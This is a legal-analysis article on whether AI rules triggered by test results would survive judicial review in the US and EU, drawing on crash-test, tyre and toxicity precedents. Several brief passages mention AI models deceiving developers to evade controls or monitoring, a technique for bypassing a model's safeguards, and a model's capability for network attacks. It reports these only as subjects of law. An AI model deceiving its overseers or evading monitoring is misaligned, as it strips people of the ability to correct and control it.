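# Can AI rules based on test results survive judicial review?

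## What are evaluation-based AI obligations, and how are they challenged in court?

An evaluation-based obligation is a legal duty that depends on a test or measurement of an AI model. The result may trigger the duty, define what it requires, or show that a company has met it. Lawmakers use such duties mainly for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. A measurement is one way to single out those models so that the law doesn't burden every software firm. A company that faces legal consequences because of a measurement may go to court and argue that the test was unsound, that the rule was too unclear to follow, or that the government gave it no chance to respond.

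Few courts have ruled on AI evaluations. The most relevant judgments come from older disputes over crash dummies, toxicity tests, vacuum cleaners and chemicals, so applying them to AI requires reasoning by analogy.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when prompted and equipped to do its best. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an article on federal testing of AI, gives an example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, could with some reliability run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Such a finding depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training) that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough,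 so these tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot.

A disposition, which researchers also call a "propensity", is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), the state's law on frontier AI, provides an example. It requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Many models could deceive if told to, but the reporting duty concerns a model that actually does so, and it excludes deception that shows up in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

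A legal test of what a model can do can closely resemble a test of what it tends to do. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in 2025, broadly defined the models it covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the definition included models that perform well at dangerous tasks, including evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". This criterion concerns capability, so a model could meet it without ever having misled anyone of its own accord.

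### Four uses of a test

Governments use tests for four legal purposes: deciding whom a law covers, requiring developers to test, setting a pass mark, and justifying an order against one company.

SB 53 uses a measurement to determine what it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Lawmakers use the amount of computation as a stand-in for what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". It also allows direct assessment with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

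The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses test results rather than a computing threshold to decide which models it covers. Federal agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary on its face. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed it in mid-October.

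SB 53 also imposes a duty to test, though indirectly. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. When they deploy a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The legislature did not prescribe a test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Attorney General can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its own framework or makes materially false statements about it.

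Pass marks appear to be rare. A pass mark would bar the sale of a model with a failing score, much as a mandatory crash standard bars the sale of a car that fails it. SB 53 sets no pass mark, and a clause in the June 2026 order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under SB 53, a developer can create a pass mark for itself. If its framework promised never to release a model above some danger level, it would have to keep that promise. But it could also rewrite the framework, provided that it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

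Doubts about legal authority help explain the gap at the federal level. Ball and Frazier reviewed the statutes a president might use to force developers into testing, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, and concluded that none was a good fit. An analysis of the June order in Just security, an online law journal, made the same point, arguing that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that lacked the backing of an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), however, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

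On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an order against a single company, directing Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that in practice it had to switch both models off for all customers. It believed that a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards had prompted the order, and said that it had received only verbal evidence of the technique. But a senior administration official said that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the Commerce Department's controls, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If Anthropic is right, the order was based on a test result, whereas on the official's account it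 was based at least partly on a judgment about the company, not on a capability or disposition of the model.

### Who reviews what in the United States

The legal form of a measure matters as much as the test it contains. The main federal provision on judicial review is section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Scope of review* (2014). Under paragraph (2)(A), a court must set aside agency action, findings and conclusions that it finds to be arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise not in accordance with law. In practice, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. They decide this on the administrative record, which is the evidence the agency had before it when it made its decision. The neighbouring paragraphs also require courts to set aside action that violates a constitutional right or exceeds the agency's statutory powers.

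All of this applies only to "agency action", and a legislature is not an agency. If Congress put a 10²⁶ threshold in a statute without giving reasons, no court could strike the threshold down as arbitrary and capricious. The challenger would need a constitutional argument, such as that the text is too vague to tell people what it forbids. The Constitution also prohibits wholly irrational laws, but for ordinary economic regulation a court will accept any conceivable legitimate reason, even one that no legislator had in mind.

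A company has more grounds to challenge a number set by regulation than the same number set by statute. Executive Order 14110, for instance, told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for the order's reporting duties and to keep them up to date. In a final rule issued under such an instruction, the agency would have to explain why it chose one figure over another, and a company could challenge that explanation as well as the rule's constitutionality. According to *Legal Considerations*, agencies can update a definition far more easily than Congress can, but their definitions are open to legal challenges that a statute does not face.

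A rule binds everyone in a class, while an order determines the legal position of a named party. Courts can review both as agency action. The named party can usually also challenge an order on procedural due process grounds. Procedural due process is the right to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest.

Some measures escape this review. The President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that contains section 706, so a claim of arbitrariness must challenge what a department does under an executive order, not the order itself. The department's action must also be final and have legal consequences. A truly voluntary testing scheme may therefore leave nothing to sue over, which makes the dispute about whether the 2026 framework is "voluntary" legally important. Congress can also exempt actions from section 706, as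 it did for what officials do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company facing an export-control order under that Act may be left with constitutional claims and the argument that the department exceeded its powers.

State laws are challenged differently. SB 53, a California statute, sets its coverage line in its text. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition by regulation. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them, so a company has no agency explanation to challenge. Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, a state agency would have set the computing threshold from 2027. A company could have challenged the agency's figure under California administrative law, since the federal Act covers only federal agencies. The governor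 vetoed that bill in 2024.

A company that objects to SB 53 therefore has two main options. It can sue before any enforcement and ask for an injunction on constitutional grounds, or it can wait for the Attorney General to seek a penalty and argue in defence that the text gave no fair warning. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the first option against another California statute, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused the injunction. California argued in its appeal brief that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

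That defence suits a free-speech challenge, which SB 53 could also face because it makes companies publish information. Another threat is federal pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. Free speech and pre-emption are separate from the question of whether a test is sound. Congress can displace a state law even if the tests it relies on are accurate, and a speech claim is about what a company has to disclose, however good the data.

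### The action for annulment in the European Union

In the EU, the main way to challenge an act in court is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The consolidated text from the European Union (2012) gives four grounds: the institution lacked competence to act, broke an essential procedural requirement, breached the Treaties or a legal rule governing their application, or misused its powers. The list does not name arbitrariness, but challengers bring similar complaints under the third ground, where they can argue that a measure is disproportionate, that it breaches legal certainty (the principle that rules must be clear and their application foreseeable), or that an institution made a manifest error in assessing the facts.

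Article 263 also covers legislative acts, in sharp contrast with the United States, so the same four grounds apply to a law passed by the Parliament and the Council and to a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any reviewable act. A company can challenge an act addressed to it, or one of "direct and individual concern" to it. The courts read "individual" narrowly. The act must affect the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else, and being one of a few firms in a regulated market is not normally enough.

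Companies can also challenge a "regulatory act" that concerns them directly and needs no implementing measures. In its summary of a case that Inuit groups brought over EU rules on seal products, the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that a regulatory act is one of general application that did not go through a legislative procedure. The AI Act did go through one, so a developer could hardly have challenged it directly. But if the Commission used its power to amend the Act's computing threshold, the amendment would be a regulatory act because it would be general and non-legislative. Whether a developer could sue immediately would probably depend on whether the new threshold bound the developer directly or only through a later Commission decision about its model. A decision addressed to the developer would be the easiest to challenge.

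The time limit is two months from publication or notification. It has passed for the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. A company can still question the Act's validity indirectly, by raising the issue in a challenge to a Commission decision based on the Act or by persuading a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### The claim to be tested

One claim about how to write rules that last is that objective, reproducible capability criteria survive legal challenge more easily than judgments about a model's dispositions. There is hardly any case law on AI evaluations to support or refute this. The reasoning is that if the test is a fixed task, a second laboratory can run it again and count the successes, and an agency can put both results in the record. But a judgment that a model tends to deceive requires an inference from a few staged situations to how the model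 will behave elsewhere, which gives a challenger more to dispute.

This claim still calls for caution. *Legal Considerations* warns that capabilities are "far more difficult than compute to accurately measure", and that nobody could determine objectively whether a model met the broad definition in Executive Order 14110. The 2026 federal benchmark measures a capability, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot rerun it. The claim may therefore depend more on a test being objective and reproducible than on its measuring a capability. A rule's legal form can also matter more than its criterion. California's provision on deceptive models concerns a disposition, but because it is part of a statute, no court will ask whether the legislature explained it well. A federal agency that wrote a careful capability threshold into a regulation would have to defend its reasoning in detail.

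## Must a regulator's test be repeatable and accurate under United States law?

An agency that writes a test into a regulation has to defend the test on its record, and how good the test must be depends first on the statute behind the regulation. A court threw out a crash test under a statute that required objective standards, because two laboratories following the same instructions could get different results. Many statutes don't have that requirement, and in cases without it, courts have accepted tests with a good deal of error, as long as the agency had measured the error and could explain why the test was good enough for its purpose.

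### The crash dummy

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 told the government to set safety standards for cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used this power to rewrite its Standard 208 to require "passive" restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. In practice, that meant airbags. At the time, only 20 to 30% of Americans used lap belts, and only 1 to 5% used lap and shoulder belts together.

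By August 1975 every new car would have to protect its occupants in staged crashes, including a head-on collision with a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. Instruments inside a dummy would measure the protection. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g, apart from very brief peaks, and the limits were 1,400 pounds for the load on its upper leg and 1,000 on a "severity index" for its head. A manufacturer whose cars failed faced penalties of up to $1,000 per car, capped at $400,000, and an injunction against selling them.

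Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and a group of importers asked the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit to review the standard. Judge Peck, writing for the majority in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), rejected most of their arguments. He held that NHTSA could make manufacturers develop technology that did not yet exist and could choose airbags over belts, but he agreed with their objection to the test dummy.

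NHTSA had not designed its own dummy, so it told manufacturers to use one that met J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The court found three gaps in J963. It did not adequately limit the flexibility of the neck, which affects the forces that the instruments record in the head. Its procedure for checking the chest left so much latitude that two compliant dummies could register very different decelerations. It required little more than a human shape and a pliable covering for the head, and did not specify the covering's thickness. A car might therefore pass with one compliant dummy and fail with another.

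NHTSA had conceded this several times. When it first proposed J963, it warned that the specifications "may not provide totally reproducible results" but called them the most complete available. It later described the dummy as the "best available". In its last notice, it acknowledged that J963 did not define every characteristic that could affect a crash test. The engineers' own subcommittee had said in May 1971 that people should treat J963 as a guide because it was intended as a research tool. A government laboratory and the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had each called for fuller specifications.

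Peck read three requirements into the word "objective". A test must be able to give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. A rational procedure must be able to demonstrate compliance decisively. And compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. Peck took this definition from comments that the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had filed against the dummy. The group later defended the standard in court, arguing that striking it down over a test procedure would let a minor part decide the fate of the whole. Peck replied that the test procedures were central to the standard. The Act regulated only how manufacturers' hardware performed and left them free to choose the hardware itself, so without a sound test they had nothing definite to comply with.

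NHTSA had two answers to the complaint about the dummy. It promised to issue better specifications later, but the court rejected this answer because nobody can develop a restraint to pass a test that does not yet exist. The agency also offered to investigate discrepancies case by case. When a manufacturer's test showed a pass and the agency's showed a failure, NHTSA would set its own result aside if it concluded that the manufacturer had tested properly with a compliant dummy and that the difference between the dummies explained the difference in results.

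Judge Peck called this offer "illusory". It replaced an instrument reading with as many as three subjective judgments, all made by the agency, including the decisive one about what had caused the discrepancy. A manufacturer could do everything right and still not know whether its cars were legal until the agency decided. The offer was also unnecessary, because NHTSA had itself pointed out that it could specify the dummy's design with blueprints.

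The court struck down only the paragraph that required the J963 dummy and left in force everything that did not depend on it. It told NHTSA to write specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay the airbag deadline until a reasonable time after issuing them. Because every injury limit depended on the dummy, the ruling postponed the whole airbag requirement indefinitely.

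Two features of the case limit how far it applies. First, the judges derived the demand for repeatability (that a test give the same result when someone runs it again, including in another laboratory) from the words "objective terms" and from a House report that explained them. Without those words, that part of the opinion has little support. Second, the court declined to decide whether the dummy was a poor predictor of injury to human beings, as the manufacturers alleged. That would have been a question of representativeness, which is whether the test conditions match those in which people really use the product. A perfectly uniform dummy would have cured the defect that the court found, even if its neck were unlike any human neck. By the same reasoning, an AI benchmark with fixed prompts and automatic scoring could satisfy the *Chrysler* definition and still be a poor measure of what a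 model can do when a determined attacker uses it.

### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge Miller agreed with most of the opinion but would have upheld the standard. He thought the majority had merged the standard with the test for meeting it, which Congress had kept separate. The Act required safety standards to be objective, and it dealt with "methods for inspecting and testing" in a different section. In his view, the standard here was the set of injury limits, and a limit of 60 g is perfectly clear. He would have read "objective" to mean measurable. He added that objectivity comes in degrees, so an exact limit can produce valid results even with a somewhat less exact test.

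He also pointed to the rollover test, in which an inspector checks whether the dummy has stayed inside the car. He argued that even this test would fail the majority's definition, since nobody reads an instrument. Peck answered in a footnote that a simple observation is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement. That seems right, but it makes the definition less strict.

Miller's practical objection is stronger than his reading of the text. Testing methods improve along with the technology they measure. If no safety duty can begin until the government has finished its test, an industry has little reason to help finish it. Miller would have let NHTSA name the best available dummy and require manufacturers to help refine it. This approach would suit an AI regulator, whose tests may go out of date as models improve.

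But he did not think NHTSA could enforce the standard with an unfinished test. He wrote that the agency had to give the industry complete specifications within a reasonable time before the standard took effect. The judges therefore all wanted a settled test before enforcement, but they disagreed about whether the duty to prepare could start earlier.

### Belts, tyres and brakes

In the next case, *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), part of a rule survived without its test. NHTSA had required seat belts with ignition interlocks, which stop the engine from starting until the people in front buckle up. The two outer front belts had to meet the same injury limits, measured with the same dummy. Peck held that those limits were invalid because the dummy was, which both sides accepted. Ford wanted the whole amendment sent back, but the court refused because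 an older standard already specified the strength of seat belts in detail and could take over. Ford still had to install the interlocks.

Three years later the same court set a lower standard for a test used to grade tyres. The 1966 Act also required a tyre grading system to help people choose between tyres. In NHTSA's test for tread wear, convoys of cars drove about 6,400 miles round a 400-mile course near San Angelo, Texas. One car in each convoy carried "course monitoring tyres", whose wear showed how harsh the road and weather had been. In *B. F. Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1976), Edwards observed that a household yardstick changes length with heat and moisture, so it is useless for precision engineering but still good enough for use at home. NHTSA had no power to ban a tyre with a poor grade, so at worst a manufacturer would have to accept a lower price. For grading,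 the procedures had to be "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable", and the court found that most of them were.

The court did send two matters back to NHTSA. The agency had tested its radial monitoring tyre twice and relied on only one of the tests, which had produced unsatisfactory variation. NHTSA blamed an unnamed vehicle malfunction. Judge Edwards would not let the agency base its choice on a single test with an admitted and unexplained flaw. The court also asked NHTSA to consider warning buyers about what the grades left out. For instance, the traction test measured only stopping in a straight line.

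Penalties were again at stake in a challenge to a standard for the air brakes of heavy lorries. Manufacturers had to show that a lorry could stop within a set distance on roads with a "skid number", a measure of the friction between tyre and road, of 75 (dry) or 30 (wet). They objected that the skid number of any real surface changes with time and use. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), Judge Ely wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the test was still objective, because identical conditions would give identical results. But he found it impracticable, because a manufacturer could be sure of passing only if it designed for roads more slippery than the rule described.

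NHTSA replied that it tested on a stickier surface, with a skid number of about 85, to give manufacturers a margin. The court held, much as in *Chrysler*, that informal assurances were not enough and that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could "rely upon with certainty". Ely added that future officials might judge compliance differently, and that exposing companies to penalties on those terms was inconsistent with due process. A 1998 case about Chrysler's seat belts addressed a related point about fair notice.

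The same decision struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles per hour because the antilock devices that manufacturers had fitted to meet them kept breaking down on the road. Spot checks by a trucking company and General Motors had found that 48 to 65% of the devices were not working, while NHTSA had tested three tractor-trailers. This problem was separate from repeatability, since a track test could be objective and still provide too little evidence of whether the rule made the roads safer.

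### Review where the statute is silent

California's SB 53 contains no requirement like the one in the 1966 Act, and no federal statute yet requires an agency to regulate frontier models by objective tests. Courts would probably review a federal AI rule only under the general arbitrary-and-capricious standard in section 706.

The leading case on that standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), followed from the dispute over the dummy. NHTSA had eventually adopted a passive-restraint requirement, but rescinded it in 1981. The Supreme Court held the rescission arbitrary. It said a rule can fail if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to a difference of view or to expertise. Repeatability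 is not on the list, so a court can strike down a rule over a noisy test only if the agency failed in one of those ways, for example by never considering the noise. The Court also said that an agency may act under uncertainty, but cannot justify its action merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

In the same month the Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which favours agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no significant radiation. Nobody could test this, since the waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years. The Court upheld the assumption, noting that the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations. The justices wrote that a court must generally be at its most deferential when an agency makes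 predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to "simple findings of fact".

An agency regulating AI could therefore expect more deference on its forecasts than on whether its tests are repeatable. A forecast that models above some level of ability will make serious cyberattacks more likely looks like a frontier prediction. Whether a benchmark gives the same score twice is closer to a simple fact, which anyone with access to the model and the test can check.

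The Supreme Court has since made both points again. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies and may act on imperfect data if they are open about the gaps. But in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it put an air-pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably not given a reasoned answer to commenters' concern about whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some states dropped out.

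The Supreme Court made its strongest recent statement on deference in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices ruled 8–0 that an appeals court had given too little deference to the federal board that reviewed the environmental effects of a new railway in Utah. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the Court applied the phrase "most deferential" to an agency's predictive and scientific judgments. The firm contrasts the ruling with *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court held that judges owe agencies no deference on what a statute means.

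Commentators disagree about how far *Seven County* reaches. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests it could restore robust deference to agencies on questions of fact, science and policy in general. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) offers a narrower reading, in which the ruling extended deference to almost every choice an agency makes in an environmental review. On that reading, the ordinary standard should presumably still apply where a flaw in the review means the agency failed to consider all relevant factors or to explain its action reasonably.

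The narrower reading is safer for AI rules. The statute in *Seven County* requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not restrict what they decide afterwards. An AI rule that tied duties and penalties to a score would impose much more on the companies it covered. Under *Loper Bright*, if Congress did require "objective" AI tests, judges would also decide for themselves what the word meant, and *Chrysler* would be an obvious case for them to consult.

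### How much variation is too much?

NHTSA had defended its tyre tread-wear test in *Goodrich*, and the grades went into use in 1979 and 1980. But in 1983 the agency suspended them indefinitely, saying that the test results varied so much that the grades misled buyers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Steed*, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the suspension was arbitrary (Mikva, 1984).

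Manufacturers' data showed that repeat tests of similar tyres could differ by up to 80 points, on a scale where most results fell between 100 and 300. But when the manufacturers first challenged the rule, their data had shown differences of up to 110 points, and NHTSA had told a court that the test was reliable enough. NHTSA did not explain why it now considered the test unreliable when the differences were smaller. Its own evidence was a statement that its compliance data included "examples" of significant variability.

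In court, NHTSA relied on a newer study, which found that the average grade of nominally identical radial tyres should not shift by more than 24% on a retest. Mikva pointed out that this was a maximum and that typical variation might be much lower. NHTSA had also counted as "variability" some manufacturers' practice of grading their tyres lower than the test supported. The rules allowed this because a grade was supposed to guarantee a minimum.

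NHTSA conceded that the three main measurable causes of the real variation (scales, tread-depth probes and wheel alignment) seemed readily correctable. But it had not explained why it could not keep the grades while it corrected those problems. The judge compared its reasoning to a manual for "the compulsive perfectionist". NHTSA reinstated the grades in a final rule on 19 December 1984.

*Steed* does not show that a 24% shift is acceptable in every test, because Congress had ordered a grading system by 1968, the grades only informed buyers, and an agency that reverses a settled policy has to justify the change. Courts would review a new test more closely if it decided whether a company could sell its product. The case is most useful against an agency that wants to abandon testing. If Congress ordered an AI evaluation programme and an agency later dropped it because benchmark scores were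 noisy, *Steed* would require the agency to explain how noisy they were and why it could not improve them.

The closest precedent for a test that can lead to penalties concerns waste water. The EPA measures some discharges by their effect on living things. Laboratories put minnows, water fleas or algae into samples at several dilutions and record how well they grow and reproduce. Power companies and other dischargers argued that animals vary too much for this kind of test. In *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the same appeals court that had decided *Steed* rejected the challenge (Randolph, 2004).

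The opinion divides accuracy into precision and bias. Precision is how closely repeated tests of one sample agree, and bias is how far their average lies from the true value. A laboratory can measure the bias of a chemical test by mixing a known amount of a substance into pure water. It cannot measure the bias of a toxicity test, because the test itself defines toxicity and there is no independent true value for comparison. The court accepted that this did not make the test unreliable, but it meant that the EPA had to support the test in other ways.

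AI capability tests raise the same difficulty, because no reference model has a known, true quantity of "cyberattack capability". Under the reasoning in *Edison Electric*, an agency would have to show that repeated runs of its benchmark agreed well enough and that the score was related in some way to events outside the laboratory. It would not have to prove that the benchmark was free of bias in this technical sense.

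The two sides drew opposite conclusions about precision from essentially the same data. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by their average. The EPA recorded, as a percentage, how far a laboratory had to dilute a sample before it stopped doing harm. For one set of samples, it calculated a coefficient of about 0.43, which was within the range of 0.03 to 0.64 for chemical methods it had already approved. The dischargers got 1.47 because they first converted the results to "toxicity units" by dividing 100 by each percentage.

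Converting test results to toxicity units can inflate their spread. Suppose three tests of one sample give 100%, 100% and 10%. Their coefficient of variation is about 0.6. In toxicity units the same results are 1, 1 and 10, and the coefficient is about 1.1. The court called the dischargers' choice of scale an error and accepted the EPA's figure.

The EPA and the dischargers also defined false positives differently. The EPA counted a false positive when a test found toxicity in a blank sample of clean water, which happened 1.3% of the time overall and no more than 5% of the time for any single test. The dischargers claimed rates of 12.5 to 56%, but they had counted every result above the median for a given sample. They did have a real worry, because a company whose permit allows three toxicity units, and whose water usually measures two but sometimes four, will occasionally break its permit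 by bad luck. Randolph treated this as a matter of precision, and noted that chance also lets some real violators pass. The EPA had also favored companies by limiting false positives to 5% while tolerating false negatives of up to 20%.

The agency succeeded largely because it had prepared. It had run a study across many laboratories without telling them which samples were blanks. More than 90% of the laboratories completed the approved tests correctly. The agency also withdrew some methods because it could not find enough laboratories for them, and it answered its peer reviewers point by point.

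The court also said that it had upheld only the method, and that a company could still argue in an enforcement case that a particular result was wrong. The EPA itself had warned officials against seeking a civil penalty based on a single test. This helps to explain why the court accepted so much variation when the judges in *Chrysler* did not. The dischargers could still contest a bad result later, and their statute did not require objective terms. In *Chrysler*, the only protection against a misleading result was the agency's promise to investigate it.

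### When a test does not fit

A precise test may still measure the wrong thing. The dischargers in *Edison Electric* argued that harm in a laboratory tank did not reliably predict harm in a river, particularly in Western states, where water chemistry differs. The EPA had studied the question, including on some Western waters, and the court thought it "unrealistic in the extreme" to demand a study for every stream. The agency's measurements had to bear a rational relationship to real-world conditions, and states could adjust for local differences when they wrote permits.

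The EPA had failed to meet that low standard ten years earlier. The Clean Air Act listed 189 hazardous pollutants, and the agency had to decide which of them were "high risk". It built a single model of a generic pollutant, a gas released at 20°C from a 10-metre chimney, instead of studying how each one spreads. The model predicted the same concentration in the surrounding air for all 189, about 5 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA classed a pollutant as high risk if this concentration was at least ten times the level people could safely breathe over a lifetime. MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, qualified because the EPA's safe level for it was 0.05 micrograms.

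MDI is a solid, not a gas, at 20°C, and it remains solid at 37°C. It barely evaporates and typically spreads as fine particles. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Ginsburg (1994) accepted that a model has to simplify and that an agency need not justify it afresh for every substance, even when it fits some of them badly. But there must be some rational relationship between the model and the known behaviour of the thing it describes, and the court found none for MDI.

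The EPA's answers weakened its case further. It offered no evidence for its claim that MDI was "likely" to leave factories at higher temperatures, and it said that it "still believes" the model was appropriate. It had also dropped a planned "reality check" against actual emissions. The manufacturers said that every plant released less than the ten tons a year the model assumed, but the EPA dismissed their data as irrelevant. The court struck MDI from the list. It gave as a second, independent reason that the EPA had said it would list only substances with serious health effects, but had relied on nasal irritation in rats to list MDI.

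Two other points in the opinion would matter to an AI developer. The manufacturers argued that MDI leaks from many points in a factory rather than from a single chimney, but they lost that argument because they offered no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect. A general complaint that a model is crude is therefore not enough. Ginsburg also wrote that the more inflexibly an agency intends to apply a model, the more closely a court will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly.

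A compute threshold is a generic model of this kind, since it uses one measurement to stand for the danger of very different systems. Suppose a federal agency set such a threshold, with no exemptions, and applied it to a large model built only to predict the weather. If the developer showed that its model could not write computer code or give instructions for a weapon, the agency would have to do more than repeat that it believed in its threshold. It might argue that Congress wanted an over-inclusive rule, or that exemptions would be too easy to abuse, but it would have to do so on the record. Ginsburg also deferred to the EPA's reading of the statute when accepting that the agency could use a model at all. *Loper Bright* has since removed that kind of deference, so a court today would decide for itself whether the law allowed a generic test.

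### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which as written sets stricter requirements for agencies than the courts do. Among other things, it calls for science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must publish the data and models, including any source code, behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. Policies that protect national security and confidential business information override this duty, so a classified AI benchmark like the one in the June 2026 order could stay classified. The order sets no numerical standard for reproducibility.

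A company could not sue to enforce the executive order because, like most such orders, it ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Agency heads must set up internal procedures for complaints, and a later president can revoke the order.

The order could still matter indirectly. In *Edison Electric*, the dischargers accused the EPA of departing from the criteria for validating tests that it had set out in a report to Congress. Randolph held that the report did not strictly bind the agency and that a departure from it was not automatically arbitrary, but that the agency had to explain the departure, which it had done. If a department adopted the order's principles in its own guidelines and then based an AI rule on a test that nobody could reproduce, a challenger could demand the same kind of explanation. Without one, the challenger could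 claim that the department had contradicted its own policy without giving a reason, an ordinary complaint under section 706.

### What the explanation has to contain

None of these courts set a maximum error rate; they judged the error in light of the test's purpose. A shift of up to 24% did not justify abandoning a consumer label. A coefficient of variation of 0.43 was acceptable in a test that could support penalties, because other approved tests varied as much and companies could contest individual results. Nobody had quantified the variation caused by a crash dummy's loose neck, but it was still unacceptable because the statute required objectivity, the penalties followed from the readings, and the agency could have fixed the problem with a set of drawings.

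An agency in the EPA's position that used an AI capability test would want to know how much scores vary when the same laboratory repeats the test and when another laboratory runs it. It would need something like a blank sample, perhaps a model that everyone agrees lacks the capability, to measure how often the test gives a false positive. It would also need evidence connecting the score to real misuse, and an answer for any developer who could show in detail that the test did not suit its model. AI tests have sources of error that tests on minnows do not, such as the choice of prompts, but nothing in these cases suggests that a court would reject a test merely for having them.

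An agency has to measure a test's reliability before it bases a rule on the test. The study that produced the 24% figure in *Steed* appeared three months after NHTSA suspended the grades, and the court was reluctant to consider it at all because the agency could not have relied on it when it decided. An agency that set an AI threshold first and measured the test's reliability afterwards would face the same objection, however good the measurements were.

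## How precisely must a rule say what it forbids?

An agency can lose in court because its rule is unclear, even if it measured its test thoroughly and explained its choice well. A statute such as SB 53, which no court reviews for arbitrariness, can be challenged on the same ground. The objection rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process and takes two forms. A court will strike down a law for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Under the related rule of fair notice, the law may be valid, but the government cannot penalise anyone under a reading they could not have known.

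Neither rule requires numbers. Courts have upheld many laws that use words such as "reasonable", usually because something other than the enforcing official's opinion determined whether a person had complied.

### Noise, with and without a decibel limit

In April 1969, about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, in support of Black students' complaints. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned. A court fined him under an ordinance against wilfully making any noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The ordinance set no decibel limit. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it, though Justice Marshall called the question close.

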